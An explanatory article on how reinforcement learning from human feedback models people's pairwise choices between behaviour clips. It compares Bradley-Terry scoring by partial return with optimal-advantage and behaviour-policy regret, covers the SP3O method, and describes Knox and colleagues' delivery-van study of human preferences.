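# Regret-based and Bradley-Terry preference models in learning from human feedback, and the optimal-policy assumption

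## How a system learns from comparisons of behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a program on people's judgements of its behaviour instead of a goal that a designer wrote in advance. The judgement is usually a comparison. For example, a person watches two short clips of a simulated robot, or reads two answers from a chatbot, and picks the better one. After hundreds or thousands of these choices, the program should behave roughly as the person wanted.

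A person's choice between two clips does not show why they made it, so a program needs a preference model to learn from it. This is a formula that turns a guess about the person's goal into a probability that they will pick one clip over the other. The usual formula scores each clip by the reward collected in it. Another scores each clip by regret, meaning how far the decisions in it fall short of the best available ones. Researchers disagree about which formula describes people better and which one trains better programs. Since 2025 they have also disagreed about how to measure regret when the behaviour shown came from a program that was far from optimal.

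### States, policies and values

Reinforcement learning treats behaviour as a sequence of steps. At each step, the agent (the robot or program that acts) is in a situation called the state s and takes an action a. The transition is the move to the next state, which may be partly random. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. The reward r(s,a) is a number for how good a single step is, and the return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onward. Many researchers multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 that arrives in 15 steps counts for 0.86 now.

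V^π(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows policy π. Q^π(s,a) is the expected return if it takes action a first and follows π afterwards. The difference, A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s), is the advantage of the action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses chess as an example. V is the value of a position under a fixed way of playing, Q is the value of the position together with the next move, and the advantage is what that move gains over the player's usual play. The optimal policy π* has the highest V in every state. Its value functions are V* and Q*, and Q*(s,a) − V*(s) is the optimal advantage.

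Suppose a delivery robot stands at a fork in a corridor and receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches its charging dock. The left passage takes 3 steps and the right one takes 7. V* at the fork is then −3, Q* for turning right is −7, and the optimal advantage of turning right is −4, because that route takes four extra steps. Turning left has an optimal advantage of 0, the highest possible value. But relative to a policy that turns left only half the time, whose V at the fork is −5, turning left has an advantage of +2. An action's advantage therefore depends on the policy it is compared with, and much of the later argument about regret concerns which policy to use for that comparison.

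### From choices to probabilities

The deep-learning form of the method goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks to play Atari games and move simulated robots without access to the true reward. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then compared segments, which are short stretches of states and actions cut from longer runs (trajectories). They saw each segment as a clip of one to two seconds. For each pair, a contractor could mark one clip as better, call the two equally good, or declare them impossible to compare, and the researchers dropped pairs judged incomparable. Each answer took three to five seconds on average, and each task took between half an hour and five hours of human time. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which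 had no obvious reward formula. The team also ran versions in which a program replaced the contractor and always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.

The two segments in a pair generally start from different states, which makes the answers harder to interpret, as the team acknowledged. A segment can look bad because the agent chose badly or because the agent started in a bad state.

To get from choices to numbers, Christiano and colleagues used a rule that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind, from wines to sports teams. Give each item a score S. The probability that someone prefers item 1 to item 2 is then

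P(1 over 2) = σ(S₁ − S₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A score difference of 2 gives about 0.88, and a difference of 4 gives about 0.98. Chess ratings follow the same curve in different units, so a score difference of 2 matches a gap of roughly 350 Elo points.

Nobody knows the scores beforehand, so a program has to find scores that fit the recorded choices. It does this by lowering the cross-entropy loss, which for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule gave to the choice the person actually made:

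loss = −Σ log σ(S⁺ − S⁻),

with S⁺ for the preferred segment, S⁻ for the rejected one, and the sum running over all pairs. If the preferred segment already scores 2 higher, the pair adds only about 0.13 to the loss. If it scores 2 lower, the pair adds about 2.13, and training changes the scores to shrink that figure. A tie counts as half a vote for each side.

The loss depends only on differences, so adding the same constant to every segment's score changes nothing. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled their learned rewards to have an average of zero and a fixed spread before using them. Under the plain logistic curve, the chance that a person picks the worse segment shrinks towards zero as the gap in scores grows. But people sometimes press the wrong button even when the choice is easy, so the team assumed that 10% of answers were random. A score difference of 2 then gives the better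 segment about a 0.84 probability of being chosen, instead of 0.88, and that probability never exceeds 0.95, however large the difference.

### One rule, several scores

The Bradley-Terry rule does not specify where the scores come from. People often describe the dispute as "regret versus Bradley-Terry", loosely using "Bradley-Terry" to mean the rule with summed rewards as the score. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) use the name this way in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* when they criticise the usual treatment of feedback on reasoning, but their own regret method passes its scores through the same logistic function. So does the regret model that Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) compare with the usual model in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. In the main experiments of Knox and colleagues, both models minimise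 the same loss and differ only in how they compute the probabilities in it.

Three scores matter here:

- Partial return is the sum of the rewards collected within the segment.
- Optimal-advantage regret adds up how much expected return each action in the segment gives away, on the supposition that optimal behaviour follows it.
- Behaviour-policy regret adds up, step by step, the gap between the best expected return from that state, V*(s), and the return to expect from the action when the policy that actually produced the segment carries on afterwards, Q^π(s,a).

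Both versions of regret enter the Bradley-Terry rule with a negative sign, so a segment with lower regret is more likely to be preferred. The two versions differ if the robot at the fork correctly turns left but its policy tends to make it dawdle further down the passage. Optimal-advantage regret for the turn is zero. Behaviour-policy regret is above zero because it includes the dawdling expected later, even if the clip ends before any of it happens.

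Knox and colleagues proposed optimal-advantage regret as a model of human preference. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) introduced behaviour-policy regret in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, which treats the score as a component that a designer can define in different ways. The paper compares five algorithms, including one that scores an action by how close it is to the actions the learned policy would take, without using reward or regret.

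"Regret" also has an older meaning in reinforcement learning, where it is the total shortfall an agent accumulates over many episodes while it is still learning. Kim and colleagues point out that their usage differs, because regret in preference learning is a sum over the steps of a single recorded segment or trajectory.

### Fitting a reward first, or a policy directly

Most work on RLHF has used two stages. In the first, a neural network learns a reward function by minimising the cross-entropy loss on the comparisons. In the second, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm searches for a policy that maximises the learned reward. This approach reduces the need for human feedback because the learned reward can grade any amount of new behaviour that no person has looked at. Christiano and colleagues needed feedback on less than 1% of their agent's interactions with the environment. They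 fitted the reward and trained the policy in parallel, rather than running each stage once in order, and kept collecting comparisons of new clips from the improving policy. They found that this kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text or, in simpler treatments, the whole answer. Developers usually fine-tune the model on example answers before the two stages.

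Much of the difficulty arises in the second stage. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, repeat the standard criticisms that policy gradient algorithms rely on very noisy estimates of which way to change the policy and that approximate dynamic programming can become unstable. Earlier researchers worked around these difficulties by studying small tasks or by treating a whole chatbot answer as a single action with a single reward.

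The one-stage alternative drops the separate reward network and the reinforcement-learning loop. It writes the score of a segment directly in terms of the policy's action probabilities, then fits the policy to the comparisons with the same cross-entropy loss, much as one would train a classifier. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) did this for language models and now has many variants. Justifying this approach requires showing that action probabilities carry the same information as rewards or advantages. In ordinary reinforcement learning they don't. When one action is best, an optimal policy puts all its probability on that action, so the probabilities show which action is best but not how much worse the others are.

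### Maximum entropy and the link between policies and advantages

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning gives the agent a bonus for randomness. At every step, the agent receives its reward plus α times the entropy of its policy in that state, where the temperature α sets the weight of entropy relative to reward. Entropy, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), measures how spread out the action probabilities are. With two actions, it is 0.69 when both are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. In *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017) wanted such policies for robots because a policy that retains several good ways of doing a task explores better and adapts more easily to a new task.

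For preference learning the useful part is a formula, which Brian Ziebart derived in 2010 and Haarnoja and colleagues restate. Under this objective the optimal policy satisfies

α log π*(a|s) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s).

Here Q* and V* include entropy bonuses as well as rewards, and V*(s) = α log Σ exp(Q*(s,a)/α), where the sum is over the available actions. In a state with two actions whose Q* values are 1 and 0, the optimal policy at α = 0.5 chooses the better action with probability 0.88. V* is about 1.06, so the optimal advantages are about −0.06 and −1.06. Even the better action has a slightly negative advantage, because V* includes the entropy bonus for the current step and Q* does not. At α = 10 the policy is nearly random, choosing the better action with probability 0.52, and as α approaches 0 the problem reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning.

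The formula can be used to compute the policy from the optimal advantages, or the advantages from the policy. So a score made of optimal advantages can be rewritten as a sum of α log π(a|s) over the segment, which a program can calculate from the policy alone. Hejna and colleagues built their one-stage algorithm on this substitution. The substitution is exact only if "optimal" means optimal in the maximum-entropy sense, so it relies on the assumption that the person choosing between clips has that sense in mind.

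Behaviour-policy regret needs one more tool, because it compares two policies: the one that acted and the optimal one. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For two policies in the same state it is

KL(π||π*) = Σ π(a|s) log [π(a|s) / π*(a|s)].

Let π give two actions the probabilities (0.5, 0.5), and let π* give them (0.9, 0.1). Then KL(π||π*) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51, using natural logarithms. The divergence is zero when the policies agree and positive otherwise. Swapping the two policies changes the value, so KL(π*||π) is about 0.37 here.

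If an agent draws one action from π instead of π* and then behaves optimally, it loses α KL(π||π*) in expected return, counting the entropy bonus. Its expected return is the average under π of Q*(s,a) − α log π(a|s). The maximum-entropy formula gives Q*(s,a) = V*(s) + α log π*(a|s), so this average equals V*(s) − α KL(π||π*). With α = 1, one coin-toss step in the example therefore lowers expected return by about 0.51.

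Language model developers use the same divergence to keep the new policy close to a reference policy π_ref, usually the model before preference training. Kim and colleagues replace the entropy bonus with a penalty of α KL(π||π_ref) at each step. The formula for the optimal policy has the same form, but with a probability ratio in place of the probability: α log [π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] = Q*(s,a) − V*(s). If π_ref gives every action the same probability, this is the maximum-entropy formula up to a constant.

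## Scoring a segment by its rewards or by its decisions

With partial return as the score, the Bradley-Terry rule becomes

P(1 over 2) = σ(Σr₁ − Σr₂),

where Σr₁ and Σr₂ are the sums of the rewards in the two segments. The model is cheap to use, because a network that guesses rewards can score any clip by looking at that clip alone.

Partial return, the sum of a segment's rewards, leaves out where the segment began and where it ended. Knox and colleagues give the example of two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. The first clip shows the car heading for the wall and stops just before the crash. In the second, the car starts out about to crash and escapes with a scrape. The scrape lowers the second clip's reward, but the first clip ends too early to include the penalty for the crash, so the first clip has the higher partial return. Knox and colleagues suspect that most readers would prefer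 the second. The partial return and regret models also give different results in tasks where the reward stays constant until the end, such as chess, Go and football, and in tasks where the aim is to reach a goal quickly.

### Regret when every action has one result

Regret is easiest to derive when chance plays no part. Knox and colleagues work with ordinary rewards, without the entropy bonus, and mostly without discounting. Before step t, the best return still available is V*(s_t). After the step, the agent has collected the reward r_t and can still get V*(s_{t+1}) from its new state. The regret of the step is the difference:

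V*(s_t) − [r_t + V*(s_{t+1})].

This is zero for an optimal action and positive for any other. Adding up the regrets of a two-step segment gives

[V*(s₀) − r₀ − V*(s₁)] + [V*(s₁) − r₁ − V*(s₂)] = V*(s₀) − (r₀ + r₁ + V*(s₂)).

The value of the middle state, V*(s₁), appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels. In a longer segment every intermediate value cancels the same way, which leaves

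deterministic regret = V*(start) − (sum of rewards + V*(end)).

Partial return is still in the formula, but V*(start) and V*(end) now stand on either side of it. With its sign reversed, this score enters the Bradley-Terry rule:

P(1 over 2) = σ(regret₂ − regret₁).

Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal, and two clips both start 5 steps from the goal. In clip A the robot takes two steps toward the goal and ends 3 steps away. In clip B it takes two steps away from the goal and ends 7 steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model gives each a 0.5 probability of being preferred. The best possible return from the start is −5. Clip A's partial return plus the best possible return from its end is −2 − 3 = −5, so its regret is 0. For clip B the same sum is −2 − 7 = −9, so its regret is 4. The regret model therefore gives clip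 A a probability of σ(4), or about 0.98, of being preferred.

### Correcting for luck

Deterministic regret misjudges decisions when the same action can turn out well or badly. It counts bad luck after a good decision as a mistake, and it can assign negative regret to a foolish decision that turns out well, which would make that decision better than optimal.

Knox and colleagues remove the luck one step at a time. Q*(s_t,a_t) is the return to expect from an action before anyone knows how it will turn out. The return available afterwards is r_t + V*(s_{t+1}). The effect of luck on that step is therefore

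[r_t + V*(s_{t+1})] − Q*(s_t,a_t),

which is positive after good luck, negative after bad luck and zero on average. When this is added to the deterministic regret of the step, the terms r_t + V*(s_{t+1}) cancel and V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t,a_t) remains. Over a whole segment,

regret = Σ [V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t,a_t)].

This is optimal-advantage regret. The correction restores the property the derivation started from, that a segment has zero regret if all its actions are optimal and positive regret otherwise, regardless of how random transitions turn out. Cho and colleagues later objected to using Q* for behaviour from a policy far from optimal.

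Knox and colleagues mention buying a lottery ticket as a case where the scores differ. Suppose someone must put 2 now into either a lottery ticket, which has a 1% chance of a prize of 100, or a savings account, which returns the 2 later. The ticket is worth −2 + 1 = −1 on average and the account is worth 0, so saving is optimal and V* at the start is 0. The clips being compared stop just after the draw, before anyone has received any money.

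| Clip | Partial return | Deterministic regret | General regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a ticket and wins | −2 | −98 | 1 |
| Buys a ticket and loses | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Puts the money in the account | −2 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose someone compares the winning ticket with the savings account. The partial return model gives each a 0.5 probability of being preferred, because both people have paid 2. The deterministic regret model gives the winning ticket a probability close to 1, because the winner is about to collect 100. The general regret model gives the account a probability of 0.73, because buying the ticket was a bad decision even though the ticket won.

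If the clips continue until the money arrives, the winner's total is 98 and the saver's is 0, so the preference under partial return reverses and now favours the ticket, by the same margin of 98 as deterministic regret. The margins match because, when two segments start in the same state and both run to the end of the task, V*(start) is the same for both and V*(end) is zero, so their deterministic regrets differ only through their rewards. If no transition in either segment depends on chance, general regret also equals deterministic regret, and the two preference models coincide. This can happen with two full runs through a maze from the same entrance, but generally not with short clips cut from the middle of different runs.

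### What unlimited comparisons would reveal

Knox and colleagues collected human choices to test whether people actually judge by regret. They also asked which way of judging would give a learner more information about the goal, if a designer could choose how people judge.

Their criterion is identifiability. A learner fits a reward function and discount factor to a data set in which every possible pair of segments of a given length appears infinitely often, with each choice drawn from the preference model under study. The preference model is identifiable if every best fit has exactly the same optimal policies as the true reward function and discount factor, for any task and any segment length. The learner doesn't have to recover the original numbers, since doubling every reward, for example, leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

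Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model passes this test:

1. With unlimited data, a best-fitting reward must reproduce the true choice probability for every pair. It therefore ranks all segments in the same order as the true reward does.
2. Regret cannot fall below 0, and it equals 0 only for segments in which every action is optimal. These segments share the top of the ranking.
3. Because the data contain every segment, the top group shows every optimal action in every state.
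4. A policy is optimal exactly when it uses only such actions. The learned reward and the true one have the same top group, so they have the same optimal policies.

The proof's only requirement for the choice rule is that people pick the segment with lower regret more than half the time and split evenly when regrets are equal. The logistic curve satisfies this, and so does a person who never makes a mistake. The second step of the proof relies on regret having a fixed minimum. Partial return has no such bound, and the segment with the largest sum of rewards may consist of terrible decisions, as with the car just before the crash.

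The theorem assumes that the learner can calculate regret exactly, which takes a lot of computation. Whenever the learner changes its guess about the reward, V* and Q* change, so in principle it has to solve the whole task again. In their experiments, Knox and colleagues approximated these values using a set of policies prepared beforehand.

They also tested how much of the advantage remains with limited data. On 100 randomly generated grid worlds, each preference model labelled pairs of three-step segments and then learned from its own labels. With 30 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour in 83 worlds and the partial-return model in 73. With 3,000 comparisons, the counts were 96 and 91. So regret does better even when each model describes its own data perfectly, though the margin is moderate on these small tasks.

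### Where partial return loses information

Knox and colleagues prove that partial return fails the same test in three settings, including noiseless choice, where people always pick the segment with the higher sum of rewards. In their example, an agent can play safe for a reward of 0 or take a gamble that gives a prize half the time and −10 the other half. If the prize is 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and the agent should take it. If the prize is 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 and the agent should play safe. People who judge by partial return rank winning first, playing safe second and losing last in both cases, so the two rewards produce identical data even though the optimal behaviour is opposite. People who judge by regret prefer both gambling segments to the safe one when the prize is 11, even the segment in which the agent lost, and prefer the safe one to both when the prize is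 9.

Knox and colleagues connect this to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's utility theory. A ranking of outcomes shows which is better but not by how much, and a decision about a gamble depends on the size of the difference. Deterministic regret has the same weakness because it also ranks outcomes.

The failure can also occur without randomness. Suppose an agent at a junction can leave a building at once for a reward of −10, or leave through a second room in two steps with equal rewards. If each step's reward is −4, the room is the better way out, with a total of −8. If each step's reward is −6, the total is −12 and the agent should leave at once. In both cases, when one-step segments are compared by reward, the −10 exit loses to every other step and the other steps tie with one another. Knox and colleagues show how to build such a case for any fixed segment length.

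Human error partly fixes this, because under the logistic curve the error rate depends on the size of the gap, so it can be used to estimate that gap. But in the gambling example, a person comparing the win with the safe choice would err about once in 60,000 choices if the prize is 11 and about once in 8,000 if it is 9, and nobody collects enough answers to one question to measure rates that low. Knox and colleagues also object in principle to a method that works only if people's mistakes follow one exact formula.

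Experiments tested this point on small grids that had a safe exit worth 50 and risky exits that paid one of two amounts with equal probability. Each pair of amounts had ten grids, with 3,000 comparisons per grid. When a risky exit paid 1,000 or −50, partial return never led to near-optimal behaviour, with or without noise in the labels. When it paid 100 or −1,000, partial return failed on all ten grids with noiseless labels and succeeded on all ten with noisy ones. Partial return always succeeded with the two milder pairs of amounts, and regret succeeded in every case.

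The most important setting in practice is one where runs can differ in length, and noise does not help there. Adding a constant c to the reward of every step raises the partial return of an L-step segment by cL. When both segments have L steps, the increases cancel and every choice probability stays the same, but the best behaviour may change. In the step-cost example, adding 2 changes the reward per step from −1 to +1. A robot trained on the first reward hurries to the goal, while one trained on the second avoids the goal for as long as it can. A learner cannot determine which of these robots the person wants from comparisons of equally long clips.

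When every run from a given state lasts equally long, the constant makes no difference, because it raises every policy's return by the same amount. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why researchers so often force their tasks to a fixed length. Regret doesn't have this problem, because a shift that changes which actions are optimal also changes which segments have zero regret.

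Knox and colleagues propose a partial remedy. They fix the reward after the end of a task at 0 and include clips in which the task ends early. If the robot reaches its goal on the first step of a two-step clip, its total reward is −1 instead of −2, so comparing that clip with an ordinary one shows whether steps are good or bad. Without such clips, partial return did worse on the random grid worlds but regret did not, and the same happened, more severely, with choices made by people. The remedy assumes that people count the time after the task as worth nothing, but someone who wants the robot free for its next job might not. Other researchers, including Christiano and colleagues, rescale the learned rewards, which also settles on one constant but doesn't explain why that one is right. The problem has persisted. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), a follow-up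 study, added 50 pairs with computer-generated labels to each data set to make up for it.

Single-step segments scored by reward also give no information about the discount factor γ. Suppose one door gives a reward of 1 immediately, and a second gives nothing now and 2 on the next step. The second door is worth 1.8 if γ = 0.9 and 0.8 if γ = 0.4, so it is the better choice only in the first case. The single-step segments have rewards of 1, 0 and 2 whatever γ is, because discounting starts only with the second step of a segment. Regret includes the value of what comes next, so opening the first door has a regret of 0.8 when γ = 0.9 and none when γ = 0.4.

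Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known uses of human feedback on language models had segments of length one, with a whole answer counting as one action. The gap matters less than it may seem if the task ends after one answer, because there is no later reward to discount and γ changes no decision. It does matter if developers use the same reward to train a model over a longer conversation.

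Later researchers have accepted the comparison. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026), for example, credits the regret model with better identifiability. But the theorem's guarantee covers only choices that follow regret.

### What the regret model assumes about people

Knox and colleagues name three assumptions. The first is that choice probabilities follow the logistic curve, which psychologists and economists call the Luce-Shepard choice rule. The partial-return model makes the same assumption, so this is not an objection specific to the regret model.

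The second assumption, which is much more demanding, is that people can tell optimal segments from suboptimal ones. A person can see that a delivery van has hit a wall without knowing the best route across town, and the assumption becomes less plausible the less expertise people have. Researchers who train programs on human demonstrations often make a similar assumption, that the demonstrators act optimally apart from some noise.

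The third concerns luck. The model assumes that people prefer the better decision even when the worse one had the better outcome, as with the winning lottery ticket. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and how the interface presents the question. They suggest using deterministic regret in the formula for people who judge by outcomes, because it includes the effects of luck.

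Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, question the further assumption that the person is right about how the world works. Suppose a robot has to reach a treasure quickly, and the person wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right, next to the treasure. This person will approve of a clip in which the robot moves left. A learner that knows the real layout and takes the approval as a sign of low regret will mistake the false belief for a goal and infer that there is a large reward on the left. Marklund and Van Roy consider this a serious weakness because people often want AI systems to make the decisions they cannot make well themselves.

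They also show that a regret-based learner can learn a bad policy when people judge by rewards alone. Their example has a good state, where staying gives a slightly negative reward and leaving gives zero, and a bad state, where every action gives −1. The agent should stay in the good state. But a person who compares one-step clips by partial return will favour leaving, because its immediate reward is higher. A learner that assumes regret will infer that leaving is the better decision and move to the bad state. Knox and colleagues had seen a milder sign of this problem in their grid worlds, where learning with the regret model from partial-return labels worked less well than the reverse.

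### Scores between partial return and regret

One response is to score a segment by Σr + V*(end), which keeps the value of the end state and drops the value of the start state. Knox and colleagues tried this in an appendix, reasoning that people might ignore how promising the starting position was. On their human data, regret did as well as this score or better.

The in-between score leaves out the start value, which matters when clips begin in different places. Suppose the earlier robot, which gets a reward of −1 per step, appears in two clips. In the first, it starts 2 steps from the goal, steps away and steps back, for a score of −2 − 2 = −4. In the second, it starts 10 steps away and moves two steps straight toward the goal, for a score of −2 − 8 = −10. The in-between score ranks the first clip higher because it ends closer to the goal. Regret ranks the second higher because the robot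 wasted two steps in the first clip and none in the second.

Marklund and Van Roy use the same kind of sum, which they call the bootstrapped return, but their V represents the person's beliefs about the future, whether or not they are correct. The learner estimates r and V separately, so a mistaken belief about the left edge of the grid affects V but not r. They prove that the recovered r then matches the person's long-run preferences if the person's choices between clips are consistent with some imagined future in which the starting point eventually stops mattering.

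In a simulation, two artificial judges wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5-by-5 grid, but one of them believed that the robot could pass through the walls to the opposite side. The method recovered the same reward from either judge's choices. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for 25 squares. Learning is faster when both segments in a pair end in the same state, because V then cancels. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) also uses the bootstrapped return, with the optimal value V* at the end.

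The newest score of this type came in August 2026. In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) replace the optimal value at the end with the value of the policy that the evaluator is watching. For a segment of L steps, the score is

r(s₁,a₁) + γ r(s₂,a₂) + … + γ^(L−2) r(s_{L−1},a_{L−1}) + γ^(L−1) Q̂(s_L,a_L).

The last term, Q̂, is the evaluator's estimate of the return from the final action onward if the same policy, π_ref, is followed. The estimate may be wrong by up to a fixed amount ν in either direction. Behaviour-policy regret also uses the Q-value of the policy that acted, but it does so at every step and compares it with V*.

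Suppose the two clips that start 5 steps from the goal come from a clumsy policy that usually takes twice as many steps as necessary. Without discounting and with a perfect estimate, the clip that moves toward the goal scores −2 − 6 = −8, and the clip that moves away scores −2 − 14 = −16. The difference is 8, compared with 4 under regret, because this policy takes two steps for each extra square of distance.

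Assmus and colleagues argue that evaluators need to know less to judge by the new score than to judge regret. Judging regret takes some idea of the best possible behaviour and of how the environment responds to it. With the new score, evaluators only need to guess how the robot on the screen will continue, and the clip gives them some evidence about that. This is plausible for a walking robot, but less obvious for a policy whose habits only show over a run much longer than the clip.

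SP3O (Segment Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization) trains a policy from these choices without fitting a reward network. It shows the same pair of segments to one evaluator many times, or to many evaluators, and calculates the share of votes for each segment. It then applies the inverse of the logistic function to the share to estimate the difference in score. If 44 out of 50 votes go to the first segment, the estimated difference is about 2. The algorithm makes the actions in higher-scoring segments more likely and limits how much the policy can change in one update.

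The main theoretical result is that short segments are enough to improve the policy's expected return over the whole task. The gradient is the direction of change that raises this return fastest. Assmus and colleagues prove that if π_ref is the current policy, the gradient for the whole task equals the gradient computed from segments, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ^L). With γ = 0.99 and segments of 20 steps, the factor is about 5.5, which changes the size of the update but not its direction. The result holds because the term at the end of each segment accounts for all the later rewards, so every action keeps the same Q it has in the full task. It also depends on the algorithm drawing segments from all along the policy's runs, with less weight on later ones, so that states appear as often as they should. Lucky starting positions add noise to individual comparisons, but the noise averages out.

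The theorem takes the end value as exact. A companion result bounds the error when it is not. For N steps of recorded behaviour, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated value of the policy is at most

(1/(1 − γ)) √(L log(2/δ)/N) + γ^(L−1) ν.

Longer segments increase the first term, because the same N steps yield fewer segments. They shrink the second, because the evaluator's estimate applies further in the future and is discounted more. With γ = 0.99, about 96% of the evaluator's error remains in a 5-step segment and about 61% in a 50-step segment. On a simulated running robot, the best segment length grew as Assmus and colleagues allowed more comparisons, as the bound predicts.

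They compared SP3O with three algorithms that learn from whole runs, on three simulated robots. In the longest tasks, SP3O beat all three algorithms on every robot with at least one of its segment lengths. They also trained a 6-billion-parameter language model to write less toxic text, using single sentences as segments. On this task, SP3O beat an online version of DPO and roughly matched P3O, the algorithm it extends, and its results improved relative to both as the texts became longer.

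Programs, not people, made the judgments in these experiments. For the robots, a program computed the choices from the true reward, using what actually happened in the rest of the run for Q̂, and answered each question 50 times. For the language model, a toxicity classifier compared the sentences without any estimate of the future. Neither test included a regret-based algorithm. The results therefore support training on short segments, but they do not show that people judge segments by how they expect the policy to continue.

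## Whether people's preferences follow regret

Knox and colleagues taught paid subjects a small driving game, asked them to compare clips of it, and checked whether partial return or regret better predicted their answers. The researchers had set the game's rewards, so they could compute both measures exactly for every clip, but they gave the learning algorithms only the subjects' answers.

### The delivery task

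In the game, a delivery van moves one square at a time on a 10-by-10 map until it reaches its destination (a reward of +50) or hits a sheep (−50). Every other move earns −1 on plain road and −2 on brick. A coin on the square adds 1, and a roadblock subtracts 1. Coins stay in place, but they at best cancel the road's penalty, so driving back and forth over them earns nothing. No move depends on chance. Knox and colleagues wanted a game in which people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to find the best route from most squares. The regret model assumes that people recognise optimal behaviour, and this game tests the model where that assumption is only partly true.

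Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All were in the United States, had completed at least 100 earlier tasks and had an approval rating of at least 99%. Each received $5. The researchers expressed rewards in dollars and told participants to maximise the van's financial result. Participants drove the van on practice maps that each taught one or two rules, then twice on the map used for the comparisons. They then judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips, answering "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell". The researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers.

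The researchers also excluded most of the people they recruited. They removed 58 who scored below 4.5 out of 7 on a quiz about the rules, a threshold they chose after looking at the distribution of scores. They removed another 35 who had at least once preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. That left 50 people, with 1,812 answers about 1,245 different pairs. Under both preference models, hitting a sheep is the worse outcome, so the second filter doesn't directly favour either. But the remaining third understood the game better than the rest, and people who understand the game can probably judge regret more easily.

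Each clip showed three moves. There were nearly 30 million possible pairs of clips, and Knox and colleagues sorted them by two differences between the clips, one in partial return and the other in how much the best available future return changed from start to end. They chose many pairs on which the two models disagree. Suppose the van is six moves from its destination and the best route crosses one brick square. In one clip it drives three plain squares in the wrong direction, for a partial return of −3. In the other it drives three squares along the best route, including the brick, for −4. Partial return favours the first clip, but regret favours the second, because the van in the first clip has wasted three moves and needs three more to get back, which gives that clip a regret of 6 and the second a regret of 0.

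Such pairs help distinguish the models, but they make disagreement more common than it would be among randomly chosen clips. Knox and colleagues later collected a second batch of pairs solely to help the partial-return model, which had performed badly on the first. This batch included clips that ended early, to determine the constant that partial return otherwise leaves undetermined.

### How well each model predicted the answers

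Knox and colleagues compared the models by their average cross-entropy loss on people's answers, where lower is better. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant leaves the best routes unchanged but moves a model's predicted probabilities closer to or further from 50%, so they fitted one such constant for each model. They did this on nine tenths of the data, measured the loss on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every tenth had been used for testing.

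| Model | Average loss | Typical probability given to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 0.54 |
| Regret | 0.573 | 0.56 |
| Three fitted weights | 0.548 | 0.58 |

The regret model predicted individual answers better than the partial-return model, but neither predicted them well. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because an answer of "same" counts as half a vote for each clip, which gives any model a loss of at least 0.693 on that answer. Adding a fixed chance of a random answer, which Christiano and colleagues had set at 10%, didn't improve any of the models.

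The best-performing model gave separate weights to the best possible return from the start state, the partial return, and the best possible return from the end state. Partial return corresponds to weights of 0, 1 and 0, and regret to −1, 1 and 1. The fitted weights were −0.53, 1 and 0.94, scaled so that the largest was 1. People therefore seem to have counted where the van ended up almost as heavily as the rewards in the clip, but to have adjusted for where it started only about half as much as the regret model does.

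This puts the fitted weights roughly midway between regret and the in-between score that ignores the start value. The difference from regret can change which clip a person is predicted to choose. In the earlier pair of clips, one robot starts 2 steps from the goal and wastes both its moves, while another starts 10 steps away and wastes none. The second clip has lower regret, but the fitted weights give the first a probability of about 0.62 of being chosen.

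People may pay less attention to where a clip begins than to where it ends. Difficulty calculating the best possible return could also explain the lower weight on the start state, but it should have lowered the weight on the end state too, and that weight is close to the full value.

Knox and colleagues also tested whether the start and end values affected preferences independently of partial return. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, they checked whether people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more. They could do this for differences of −1 and −2, which each had more than 30 answers and covered cases on both sides of the regret model's prediction. In both groups, the rank correlation between the change in prospects and people's choices was at least 0.3 (p < 0.0001).

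This result is good evidence that partial return doesn't fully describe people's choices, but weaker evidence for regret, because several other scores also include a change in prospects. People who judged by regret would give the start value as much weight as the end value, and the fitted model suggests that these people didn't.

### Policies learned from people's answers

Knox and colleagues also wanted to know which preference model would make the van drive better. A program that learns with the regret model has to estimate V* and Q* for every reward function it evaluates.

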